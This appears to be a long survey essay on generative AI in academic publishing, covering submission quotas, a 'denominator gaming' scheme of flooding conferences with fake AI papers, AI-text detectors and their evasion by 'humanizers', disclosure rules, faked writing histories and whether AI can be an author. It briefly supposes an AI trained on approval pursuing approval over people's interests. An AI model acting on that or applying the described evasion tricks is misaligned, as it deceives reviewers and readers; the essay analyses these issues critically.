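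Under a quota, each submission uses up a place that another of the author's papers could have had, though the decision about the first paper doesn't change. In Lawford's model, every author has several papers, knows how they rank and may submit only the best few. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best two of four papers average 0.70 and the best two of ten average 0.86. So a journal with a quota can benefit when AI gives authors more papers to choose from. This only requires authors to rank their own papers correctly, which they seem to do better than they predict acceptance. Lawford cites a study of the machine-learning conference ICML in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than referees' scores did.

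Lawford compares the quota with a fee that produces the same number of submissions. The fee is better if it affects everyone equally, because an author with an unusually good batch of papers can submit more of them. But $143 means more to a doctoral student than to a professor with a grant. When authors have ten papers each and the quota is two, even a small spread in their sensitivity to the fee, with a standard deviation above about 15% of the mean, is enough for the quota to give higher average quality. If half of authors are twice as sensitive to the fee as the rest, that half stops submitting altogether once everyone has eight papers.

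Both comparisons assume a fixed number of authors. A quota of two would still let in all 300 of the weak authors above if each had one paper. According to Lawford, a related paper, *One prompt, one paper* (2026) by Lopez-Lira and Seyfi, derives the best fee and reviewing capacity for a journal when AI is driving up submissions.

### When polish is cheap

In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, Bichler and Gopal (2026) model what happens to authors who are doing real research. Each author divides effort between substance (*x*) and presentation (*y*), with a total burden proportional to *χx*² + 2*ρxy* + *κy*². *χ* and *κ* measure how burdensome substance and presentation are, and *ρ* measures how much they compete for the author's time. A journal's referees reward presentation *t* times as much as substance. Bichler and Gopal compare the journal with a platform on which AI checks papers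 for errors but nobody judges their importance.

The journal gets more substantive work from authors than the platform does when *t*, the weight referees put on presentation, is less than *κ*/*ρ*. Easier presentation lowers *κ* and therefore this limit. In one numerical example, *ρ* is 0.01 and *κ* falls from 0.005 to 0.004, so the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.4, while the referees' weight on presentation rises from 0.28 to 0.46. For an author of unit ability, the journal produces more substantive work than the platform before the change (0.862 against 0.816) and slightly less afterwards (0.754 against 0.769).

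In the model, a referee in a hurry is right to treat polish as a clue to substance even when polish is easy to produce, because able authors produce more of both. But rewarding polish leads authors to spend time on it that they could have spent on research. Bichler and Gopal recommend review forms on which referees state the contribution, its importance and the evidence for it before they recommend a decision. This makes reviews somewhat less accurate, because it discards a real clue. If polished junk becomes common enough, however, polish counts against a paper, much as it did for the LLM-assisted preprints that Kusumegi and colleagues studied.

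The example needs rather special numbers, and Bichler and Gopal present it as a possibility rather than the typical case. The result also depends on polish taking up an author's time. If an LLM can polish a paper in almost no time, *ρ* is close to zero and authors give up almost no research for it. In ICLR data from 2024 and 2025, a higher presentation score went with a higher overall rating, and the association was 37–41% as strong as for the contribution score. This is suggestive at most, because the same referee gives all the scores and clear writing also makes good evidence easier to see.

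Bichler and Gopal's other main result is that accepting junk can drive genuine authors away from a journal. Good authors submit because the journal's acceptances are credible, and that credibility depends on good authors submitting. Accepted junk weakens both. In their illustration, referees accept junk as readily as genuine papers. With one junk paper for every ten potential genuine ones, 97% of the genuine authors submit, and with four, 73% do. At just under seven, participation falls from 29% to nothing, and removing some of the junk afterwards doesn't bring the authors back. These figures come from invented parameters, so they aren't forecasts for any actual journal. The result suggests that journals should track how much junk they accept, since a journal that never accepts any can become slow but can't lose its authors this way.

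Hakobyan (2026) models a journal where authors use AI to polish papers and referees use it to produce plausible reports with little effort. Once AI is good enough, referees' effort drops suddenly. Before that point, the editor should raise the standard for acceptance to discourage wasteful polishing, but after it the best policy reverses.

### Denominator gaming

Many conferences accept roughly the same share of submissions every year. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* that someone could exploit this by submitting AI-written papers they expect the conference to reject. If a conference accepts 25% of four papers, one gets in. If someone adds eight worthless papers and the rate stays at 25%, three get in, all from the original four.

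If *α* is the fixed acceptance rate, *N*ₕ the number of human papers and *N*ₐ the number of worthless AI papers, the human papers' acceptance rate becomes *α*(1 + *N*ₐ/*N*ₕ). Shan and colleagues find that acceptance rates are stable at some conferences. From 2021 to 2025, NeurIPS's rate averaged 25.5%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The standard deviation was around three points at ICML and at AAAI, another large AI conference.

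The attack is less attractive at a realistic scale. Suppose a group with 20 papers of its own adds 1,000 fakes to a conference with 20,000 genuine submissions. If the conference still accepts 25% of all submissions, it accepts 250 more papers, which raises the acceptance rate for genuine papers to 26.25%. The group can expect a quarter of one extra acceptance, and its competitors get nearly all of the 250. Shan and colleagues estimate that a fake costs about $3, including submission, so the group would pay about $12,000 per extra paper. It would do much better if its papers were all just below the cut-off, but it would have to know that in advance. The attack also works only if the organisers overlook the fakes, or at least count them when deciding how many papers to accept.

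The same arithmetic applies without an attacker. If ordinary authors submit many more hopeless papers and a conference keeps its acceptance rate, its standard falls and other papers are more likely to get in. At journals with a fixed number of places, extra submissions instead make it harder for a good paper to get in. Lawford notes that the leading economics journals received far more papers in 2012 than in 1990, although they had been publishing fewer articles since the late 1970s.

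### The cost of checking

The blogger DSHR (2026) compares AI-written papers to spam and to denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a computer with requests. Such attacks work when it takes less effort to use up the victim's resources than to supply them. Mail servers keep working because a machine-learning filter sorts the mail before anyone reads it, and an equally good filter for papers would solve much of the problem.

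Ma doubts that better AI will be enough, and seems right that paper mills can keep using cheap, unreliable models however good the best ones become. Ma also argues that better generators let one person produce many more papers, while a verifier has to work through each one separately. This is less convincing, because software could check every submission automatically, as spam filters do. Accuracy is the bigger obstacle. Bichler and Gopal describe an experiment in which AI agents founded their own journal. Referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of 16 corrected versions.

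Ma proposes making papers easier to check by publishing a "blueprint" with each one, a graph that links the paper's claims to the evidence, assumptions and definitions behind them. For the earlier study of whether a chatbot changes correct answers when the user objects, the blueprint would link the main claim to the results on 500 questions and to the assumption that the test objections resemble what real users say. A reader who doubts that assumption could go straight to it. In an ordinary paper, each referee has to reconstruct these links from the prose, although the author needed to work them out only once.

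An LLM can fill in a blueprint as easily as it can write prose, and it can invent links that don't hold. So blueprints wouldn't restore the effort that writing used to take. They would help only if they made false claims quicker to find.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Ma's model for the blueprint comes from mathematicians who use the proof checker Lean. When a proof can be checked this way, it hardly matters who or what wrote it. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science, on 26 October 2026. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on at most three of them. Under the hypothesis, the time any algorithm needs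 to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

A reader of a machine-checked proof doesn't need to know how long the system worked on it or whether the system is usually careful. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement is really about 3-SAT and running time, but that is far less work than checking the whole argument. The refutation was plainly important because many other results had assumed the hypothesis. A machine-checked proof of an obscure lemma would be just as certain, but someone would still have to decide whether it deserved attention.

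Outside mathematics, formal proof covers much less of what a reader needs to know. Bichler and Gopal checked parts of their algebra in Lean, which confirms that those steps follow from the assumptions, but not that referees at real journals behave as assumed. Similarly, a reader can rerun an experiment's code and get the same numbers without learning whether the experiment measured the right thing.

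Conceptual essays are harder still to check. An essay might argue that an AI trained on human approval will come to pursue approval instead of people's interests. To check it, a reader has to decide whether "pursue" means the same thing throughout, whether the examples are typical and whether the author has left out a well-known objection. That can take an afternoon, and an LLM can write another such essay, with a different mistake, in two minutes. A person who spent a week looking for flaws in the argument has probably removed the obvious ones. Readers who can't spare an afternoon for every essay therefore have good reason to care how each one was written.

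## Provenance: disclosure, detection and records of how a text was made

Someone who wants to know how a text was written can read the author's own statement, run a program that estimates how much of the wording came from an LLM, or look through drafts and logs from the work. Most publishers rely on the statement, which takes them almost no effort to collect.

### What venues ask authors to disclose

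The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society that runs many computer-science conferences, lets authors generate text, tables and code with AI if they disclose it in the paper. It tells authors who are unsure whether a use counts to "err on the side of caution" and disclose it. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure rules at 35 of 65 leading computer-science conferences, 21 of which refer to ACM's policy. None of the field's four main societies specifies what details a disclosure should contain.

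The medical journal *JAMA* asks for much more: the tool, its version, the prompts, the dates of use and the role AI played in the research. It also doesn't allow AI to draft opinion articles or letters. Hswen, who presented these rules in the editors' panel discussion *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), called the detailed disclosure essential for evaluating and reproducing the work. Xie agreed that editors need an account of what AI did, but saw no need for an "extensive prompt dossier".

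Another panellist, Glickman, gave a statistical reason for wanting detail. Suppose the researcher who tests whether a chatbot abandons correct answers has three models analyse the same transcripts. The share of answers that changed is 19% in one analysis, 22% in another and 31% in the third, and the researcher reports only the 31%. A statement that "AI was used for data analysis" would be true, but readers wouldn't learn that the researcher had picked the most striking of three results.

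### How often authors comply

Few journal authors disclose AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 journals, 70% of which had AI policies. They searched the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI use, about 0.1%. AI writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) reports that the disclosure rate rose during the study, from about 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43%.

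Disclosure rates are far higher in some other venues. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures in 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026, which encouraged authors to disclose in a separate section, and in 40% of papers at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference where authors could disclose in a submission checklist. In economics, *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) found that the share of working papers disclosing AI use rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one in five in July–October 2026. Asking authors directly probably raises disclosure rates, but these papers are also more recent than most of those He and Bu studied, and computer scientists may feel less embarrassed about using AI.

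Readers may learn little from disclosures even when many authors include them. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph disclosure, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified the disclosure itself as AI-generated.

Authors also mostly disclose the uses that readers think least need disclosing. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure is, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing for readability was among the few tasks below 2.5. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR disclosures mentioned editing and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Editing may be much more common, so these figures don't show that authors hide the more important uses.

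A standard form can also lead authors to give the wrong answer. The formal declaration in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) lists improving readability and language as the purpose of AI use. It then adds that models took part in drafting and criticised one another's output, which the paper treats as part of the research process and reports elsewhere. Someone who read only the first sentence of the declaration would misunderstand how the paper was written.

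### What disclosure does to trust

Authors have a reason not to disclose AI use. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trust someone less after that person discloses it. The result held over 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell however the person worded the disclosure, and whether or not it was mandatory. It fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Schilke and Reimann also found that trust falls further when someone else exposes the AI use than when the person discloses it.

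Whether an author keeps more trust by disclosing AI use depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an author loses twice as much trust by being exposed as by disclosing. An author who cares only about being trusted will then disclose only if the chance of exposure is above one half. If the chance is 5%, an author who keeps quiet loses, on average, a tenth as much trust as one who discloses.

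By contrast, a 2026 experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, which Mohapatra and Pruthi describe, found that disclosure raised readers' trust in research abstracts. When an abstract had no disclosure, participants speculated about where the text came from, and a disclosure ended this suspicion. Abstracts disclosed as written entirely by an LLM still got the lowest ratings for quality and trust.

The two studies may have found different results because people assumed different things about a text without a disclosure. Disclosure can only hurt if readers would otherwise assume that a person wrote the text, but it reassures readers who already suspect an LLM if they learn that it only edited the text. If this explanation is right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal. However, Schilke and Reimann found the penalty even among people who knew about the AI use before the disclosure,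 which counts against this explanation.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) adds that many researchers trust their own judgement about AI but not their colleagues', and that authors with the least influence have the strongest reason not to disclose their use. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) concludes that longer disclosure forms make the problem worse and that publishers should focus on who is accountable for the paper. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) explains that the organisers of the World Conferences on Research Integrity instead want a common standard for disclosure. A short common form would partly satisfy both positions.

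### The EA Forum's trial

*Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure* (Fairless, February 2026) urged the EA Forum to adopt a norm of disclosing AI use. A commenter objected that this was like making writers say whether they had used Microsoft Word or a typewriter, since the author is responsible for the claims either way. Fairless replied that if 80 pages of calculations came from a calculator that makes random errors, a reader would still like to know about the calculator, even though the author had in theory checked them all.

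The EA Forum made disclosure mandatory in May. Authors had to say at the top of a post if an LLM had written text in it, but not if they had used one only for feedback or copyediting. The forum's *LLM-use policy* (2026) presents this as a middle way between banning LLM text and relying on readers' votes. A ban would have hurt writers who find LLMs helpful for getting their ideas across, while relying on votes would have wasted readers' time, because many posts looked good at first but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. A moderator also acknowledged wanting to slightly discourage using AI for the final draft.

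Under the rule, people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary notices, and readers complained about having to get past them. Meanwhile, some low-effort AI posts opened with a claim that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text. The moderators had been settling doubtful cases with a Pangram scan, which they found "remarkably accurate". On 3 July they dropped the requirement and began labelling new posts automatically.

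The forum now labels posts "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or leaves them unlabelled, depending on their Pangram scores. It uses these broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and it set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. It doesn't label comments. Authors can see the label in advance by saving a draft, and can dispute it by writing to the moderators or reporting their own post. LessWrong instead has authors put AI text in labelled sections.

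The announcement gives no error counts, so "remarkably accurate" is the moderators' impression. The preview is fair to honest authors, but it also lets someone who wants to pass off AI text as their own keep rewording the text until the label disappears.

Readers argued about labels in the comments on the policy. Nick Laing wanted AI posts labelled whether or not they were good. Laing argued that votes can filter out bad research but can't show whether a text is in a person's own words. Laing also feared that the forum would lose its distinctive voices. Supporters compared labels to ingredient lists on food.

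A critic replied that people can't see what is in food, but they can see every word of a post and judge it directly. Others noted that senior researchers have long had junior colleagues write up their ideas. Some worried that readers would prejudge a labelled post, so authors might avoid using an LLM even where it would have improved the text. Another reader thought the label shouldn't depend on who drafted the text, because someone who accepts an LLM's mistaken research and describes it in their own words avoids the label, while someone who checks every claim in an LLM's draft gets one.

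This last objection is hard to answer if labels are meant to show quality, but it doesn't affect Laing's reason, which was about the wording. The comparison with food is also stronger than the critic allows, because finding the flaw in a long argument can take an afternoon. But in July the forum stopped requiring authors to describe how they used AI in their research, though they still may. Readers can lose information as a result, because a detector can't show that an LLM chose the evidence.

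### How detectors work

Early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each word in its context, so if every word had a 1-in-20 chance, the perplexity is 20. LLM prose tends to have low perplexity because LLMs favour likely words. So does the prose of people who write with a small vocabulary or in the set phrases of a technical field.

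Pangram detects LLM text with a neural network trained on examples. Emi and Spero (2024), who founded the company behind it, paired human texts with "synthetic mirrors", LLM texts of similar length on the same subject, so that the network would learn differences in wording rather than subject. They then ran the network on a large stock of human text and retrained it with the passages it wrongly flagged and new mirrors.

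*AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) explains that Pangram splits a long document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags each window it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI text. The score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if a person wrote many of its sentences.

Detector scores depend heavily on window size. When the NeurIPS chairs switched to windows of about 100 words, the share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Part of this fall occurred because the detector became less sensitive. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten complete papers. All ten scored 100% with the default windows, but only seven scored at least 90% with the shorter ones.

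The overlap between human and LLM text also limits how accurate any detector can be. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, compares the probability that a person would produce a given text, *P*ₕ, with the probability that an LLM would, *P*ₐ. The total variation between the two distributions, TV, is half the sum of |*P*ₕ − *P*ₐ| over all possible texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. If human and LLM texts are equally common, the best possible detector has an error rate of ½(1 − TV), which is 5% when TV is 0.9. Having more text to examine can raise TV, while an LLM that imitates people more closely lowers it.

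### How often detectors are wrong

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and one open-source model on about 2,000 human passages, from novels to résumés, and on AI versions of them, as Chicago Booth reports. They proposed that an institution first decide what rate of false accusations it can tolerate and then choose a detector that stays below it. They found that only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. The open-source model wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's research brief on the study, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

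Researchers tried harder to fool Pangram in three tests from 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used passages written by 99 authors before ChatGPT, AI text from simple prompts, and AI text that imitated particular authors. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 LLM versions condense abstracts from the journal *PNAS* into key points and expand them again. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rewrite published abstracts, then ran the results through a "humanizer", a program that rewords AI text to evade detectors.

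| Test | Texts | Share Pangram flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | 495 human passages | 0% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 human abstracts | 0.02% (one abstract) |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 human abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% |
| Epoch AI | AI text from a simple prompt | At least 99.3% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Rewrites by GPT-5, the easiest model to catch | 93.5% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the hardest | 20.2% |
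| Karr and colleagues | New abstracts that an LLM wrote from the article | 97.4% |
| Karr and colleagues | LLM rewrites of the abstract alone | 64.4% |
| Karr and colleagues | All LLM versions after the humanizer | 1.5% |

Pangram almost never flagged text that a person wrote without help. These human texts all predate ChatGPT, so the false-positive rate could be higher now if people have picked up LLM phrases from their reading. Its failures to flag AI-written text are a much bigger problem. Detection also dropped sharply in Epoch AI's test when a model had samples of an author's writing to imitate, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*.

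Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, setting each to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of the rewrites by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the test, compared with more than 99% of those by the model before it. Detectors did worse on a model's text the more its word frequencies differed from those of the model they were trained on.

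Updating the detectors helped only partly. Nakajima and Mizuno caught nearly all the AI text when they ran 23 detectors together, one for each model, but they also wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram's maker retired the tested version on 30 September 2026. Its successor may do better on Muse-Glimmer, but the same problem may recur with the next new model.

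### What a flag means

Even an accurate detector can produce unreliable flags if AI text is rare. Suppose it catches 95% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 20% of 10,000 texts are AI-written, it flags 1,900 of the 2,000 AI texts and 80 of the 8,000 human ones, so 96% of its flags are right. If only 2% are AI-written, it flags 190 of the 200 AI texts and 98 of the 9,800 human ones, so only 66% of its flags are right.

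Pangram's false-positive rate in Nakajima and Mizuno's test was 1 in 5,000. At that rate, the detector in the example would wrongly flag about 2 of the 9,800 human texts instead of 98, and 99% of its flags would be right. The absence of a flag is less informative. If 20% of texts are AI-written, and all of those come from a model as hard to catch as Muse-Glimmer, seeing no flag lowers the chance that a text is AI-written only from 20% to about 17%.

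The best-known evidence that detectors are biased against second-language writers comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell recounts. They ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays written by non-native speakers without AI, and on average the detectors flagged 61.3% as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. The original essays had low perplexity, and ChatGPT's edits raised it. Schnell also cites a later study of essays from a graduate admissions test, in which purpose-built detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no sign of bias against non-native writers.

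The greater risk today is probably that detectors flag legitimate AI help used by second-language writers. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that such help is about twice as common in countries where most people aren't native English speakers. Karr and colleagues used rewrites of the abstract alone to represent this kind of help, and Pangram flagged 64% of the rewrites from 2013–15. But they didn't compare writers by first language.

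The NeurIPS chairs got a more reassuring result when they had an LLM proofread and lightly copyedit passages from ten papers published before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of them, though the sample was very small. Karr and colleagues had asked for better and more human-sounding prose, which probably led to heavier edits. It seems that authors can safely have an LLM correct their grammar without the text being flagged, but not have it improve every sentence.

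Errors are also more likely in the middle of the scale. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, on application essays written before ChatGPT. The rates were much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use. If this also holds on the EA Forum, authors will have good reason to dispute the "Partly AI-written" label more often than any other.

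Even a correct flag provides no information about the ideas in a paper, its truth or the care taken over it, because the detector learned only how LLM wording differs from human wording. A detector should not flag a paper that the chatbot researcher types up unaided, even if all 500 results are invented, but it may well flag a properly done study that an LLM translated from Portuguese. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 puts AI translations outside its scope.

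The EA Forum's moderators say that posts written entirely by AI are overwhelmingly likely to be low-quality or off-topic. It is therefore reasonable to look more closely at a post on that forum if it is flagged as AI-written, but the link between AI writing and low quality will weaken as careful authors increasingly let LLMs draft for them.

A detector would miss most of the disclosed AI use in Fourie's economics papers, because only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed it had AI-like prose. Four in five disclosures were about work such as coding, data preparation or analysis, which leaves no trace in the prose of an introduction. Of the papers that did have AI-like prose, only about one in eight disclosed any AI use.

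### Watermarks

An AI company can make its model's text easier to recognise with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. In a 2023 design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which Schnell cites, a secret rule uses the preceding word to mark, say, half of the vocabulary as "green", and the model slightly favours green words. A person writing 200 words would use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7. The chance that a person would use 140 or more is around one in 100 million.

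A watermark test doesn't depend on how people usually write, so people with a simple style are no more likely to be wrongly flagged. But it works only for models that add a watermark, and people who run an open model themselves can leave it out. Rewording the text with another model also weakens the watermark. An intact watermark shows which model produced the words, but not whether anyone checked them.

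### Records of the work

Authors could also record their use of AI as they work. In *Inspectable AI for Science*, Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) propose publishing a record of the AI's part in a paper, much as researchers publish data and code. It would include the model and its settings, the prompts, the outputs and people's later edits, all summarized on a short "inspection card". They demonstrate this on a literature review that a model drafted from people's reading notes, but they haven't tested whether reviewers would find the record useful.

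The inspection card includes a hash of the input files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. Authors can publish the hash of a log, keep the log private while referees review the paper anonymously, and later prove that they haven't altered the log.

*Agentic Publication Protocol* (Lu and Qi, 2026) proposes publishing each paper as a version-controlled folder with its code, data and instructions for reproducing the figures. Authors could add a summary of their conversations with AI agents, after removing passwords and private notes. Lu and Qi mainly want others to be able to rerun and extend the work. They cite a study in which researchers could obtain the data and code for only 44% of the *Science* papers they examined and reproduce the main findings of 26%.

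NeurIPS has already used records to decide cases. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view, required people to write the text themselves and allowed AI only for copyediting and similar small changes. The chairs rejected 178 of 969 submissions, mostly because of high Pangram scores. In 22 cases the score was lower, but the authors had denied using AI or hadn't declared it. For another 123 papers, the chairs gave authors the chance to show that they had followed the rule. They had to identify a version from before they used AI, a version from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes.

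Records are good evidence that something happened, but they can't show that nothing was left out. The chatbot researcher's log could show which run produced the 31%, and that a model suggested objecting to wrong answers as well, but the researcher might have used another model and not recorded it. Schnell makes the same point about cryptographic signatures, which don't establish that a recorded history is true or complete.

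An author could also fake the history. Someone with a finished AI-written paper could retype it into a document that tracks changes, with a few pauses and corrections, or have a script do so. For an appeal like the one at NeurIPS, an LLM could turn the finished paper into a plausible early draft. Independent timestamps would expose an author who did this after the decision, but not one who had planned ahead. *Humanly* (2026) describes a writing workspace that logs activity and issues a certificate. The log should make it obvious when someone pastes in a finished text, but it can't show whether the writer is copying from another screen.

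Full records can be too long for anyone to read, as *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) warns. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) released everything their agents wrote over a few weeks, and they estimate that a full review would take them months. They also describe an August 2026 run in which a Claude model wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics before reaching a partial result about the Riemann zeta function. That is roughly 23 million words, which would take a person about 1,550 hours, or 39 working weeks, to read at 250 words a minute. Another AI system could search such a log for a specific problem, but someone would have to know what to look for.

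A short list of decisions would be easier to use. The UC OSPO Network's *Who Did the Thinking* reviewed 547 environmental-science papers that used LLMs. The papers routinely named the model, but almost never recorded what it had suggested and which suggestions the researchers had accepted or rejected. For the chatbot paper, a few lines would be enough to record that a model proposed the second experiment, that the researcher refused its suggestion to drop 40 ambiguous questions, and that three models analysed the transcripts and got 19%, 22% and 31%. A referee could read this in a minute and ask for the log behind any line that looked odd. A dishonest author could leave out the two lower figures, but would have to fake the log too if anyone asked for it.

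## Authorship: whether an AI system can be named as an author

Even a complete record of who did what doesn't settle who should be named as an author. At the start of 2023, a nursing journal published an article on AI in nursing education by Siobhan O'Connor and ChatGPT. According to *AI co-authorship precedents*, an online fact sheet, the publisher, Elsevier, later issued a correction because O'Connor had learned that ChatGPT did not qualify as an author under the journal's rules. Elsevier removed ChatGPT from the byline and acknowledged its contribution instead. Around the same time, a preprint on ChatGPT's performance in the US medical licensing exam and an essay on the drug rapamycin also listed ChatGPT as an author. Large publishers soon announced rules against AI authors, citing cases like these.

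### The rule

In February 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, gave two reasons why an AI tool cannot be an author. The tool cannot take responsibility for the work. It is also not a legal entity, so it cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences. The American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's statement in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so the rule also covers mathematics, where AI systems have made some of their most important discoveries.

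Medical journals follow ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, which sets four conditions for authorship. An author must:

1. contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to its data or their interpretation;
2. draft the paper or revise it critically;
3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for the work.

ICMJE (2026), which added a section on AI to its recommendations in January, says that chatbots do not qualify as authors because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of ...". It also says that authors should not cite an AI system as an author.

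*Nature*'s wording is slightly more open. According to the statement quoted in UC Merced's *Nature Statement on Authorship and AI*, LLMs "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria" because accountability "cannot be effectively applied" to them. The word "currently" leaves open the possibility that a future system might qualify. arXiv treats generative AI like other sophisticated instruments and software, so authors should report significant use but not list the tool as an author.

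arXiv and ICMJE agree about AI authorship but expect different things of human authors. On arXiv, everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it, however they produced it. ICMJE's fourth condition requires an author to make sure that questions about any part of the work are "appropriately investigated and resolved". An author can do that without being able to answer the questions personally.

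### Whether an AI system can answer for a paper

The argument behind the rule is short:

1. An author must be able to answer for the work.
2. An AI system cannot be held to account.
3. So an AI system cannot be an author.

The conclusion follows only if answering for a paper is the same as being held to account. Suppose a reader asks why the study on whether a chatbot abandons correct answers includes 40 ambiguous questions. Answering for the paper could mean explaining that choice, correcting the paper if the choice was wrong, or being penalized for the mistake.

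An AI system can often explain a paper. In Lu and Qi's protocol, each paper comes with instructions for an agent that answers readers' questions about it, and the agent would still reply years after the researcher had left the field. But it can only work from the files. If nobody recorded why the 40 questions stayed in, it may offer a plausible reason that nobody had at the time. Lu and Qi don't let the agent replace the author, since a verified publication under their protocol also needs a record of human approval.

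An agent can also do much of a correction, such as rerunning the analysis and drafting the notice, but somebody has to start it, give it access to the journal's system and pay for it. By then, the session that produced the original paper is over, and the developer may have withdrawn the model.

The second premise is most convincing when applied to penalties. A one-year ban from arXiv can harm a researcher's career, but it doesn't affect a model whose operator can start a new session under another name. Any deterrent therefore has to target the operator.

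A venue could still keep a public record for each named agent, showing how many of its papers had held up. The record would be useful to readers even if the agent did not care about its reputation. But developers replace their models within months, so by the time other researchers had tested enough of an agent's papers to judge it, most people would be using a different model.

COPE's legal reason is weaker than its point about responsibility. It depends on current law, and the company that develops an AI system already has the legal standing the system lacks. The company can hold copyright, sign a licence, declare its financial interests and be sued. If legal standing were the only obstacle, Anthropic or OpenAI could sign on behalf of its model.

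### Papers that no single author can answer for

The first premise is too strong if it means that each author must be able to answer for everything in a paper. In 2015, the two largest experiments at CERN published a joint paper with more than 5,000 authors on the mass of the Higgs boson. None of those authors could have explained every part of both detectors and every step of the statistics. Journals also list authors who died before publication.

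ICMJE allows authors to divide knowledge of the work among themselves. Each author should be able to say which colleagues are responsible for which other parts, and should have confidence in the integrity of their contributions. A physicist who knows nothing about calibration can therefore refer a question about a detector's calibration to the people who calibrated it.

Defenders of AI authorship can point out that this confidence rests largely on experience, and that a good model may have a better record than a new doctoral student. That is a reason to rely on the model's work, but physicists rely on telescopes and mathematicians on proof checkers without naming them as authors. A co-author is also a person who can be asked about their part and who suffers if it was careless. If a model analysed the chatbot transcripts and no person checked the analysis, there is no one to ask about it,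 and naming the model as an author would only hide that.

The large collaboration is a good objection to arXiv's demand that every author be responsible for the whole paper, because thousands of physicists can meet that demand only nominally. It gives much weaker support to the claim that an AI system could be an author. A better first premise would be that each part of a paper must have at least one author who can answer for it.

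### Contributors and guarantors

When an author has died, the surviving authors answer for the work, though the dead author still gets credit for it. In 1997, Drummond Rennie and two colleagues proposed in *JAMA* that journals separate credit from responsibility in this way for everyone. A paper would list contributors instead of authors, describe what each did, and name some of them as guarantors of the whole.

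Journals have adopted part of this idea. ICMJE keeps the category of author but strongly encourages editors to publish what each person contributed. It admits that such lists don't settle how large a contribution has to be to qualify someone as an author. For the chatbot study, the list could record that the researcher designed the first experiment, ran both and is the guarantor, while an LLM proposed the second experiment and drafted the discussion. This would show the AI's part without implying that it could take the blame. Elsevier's correction of the nursing article had much the same effect.

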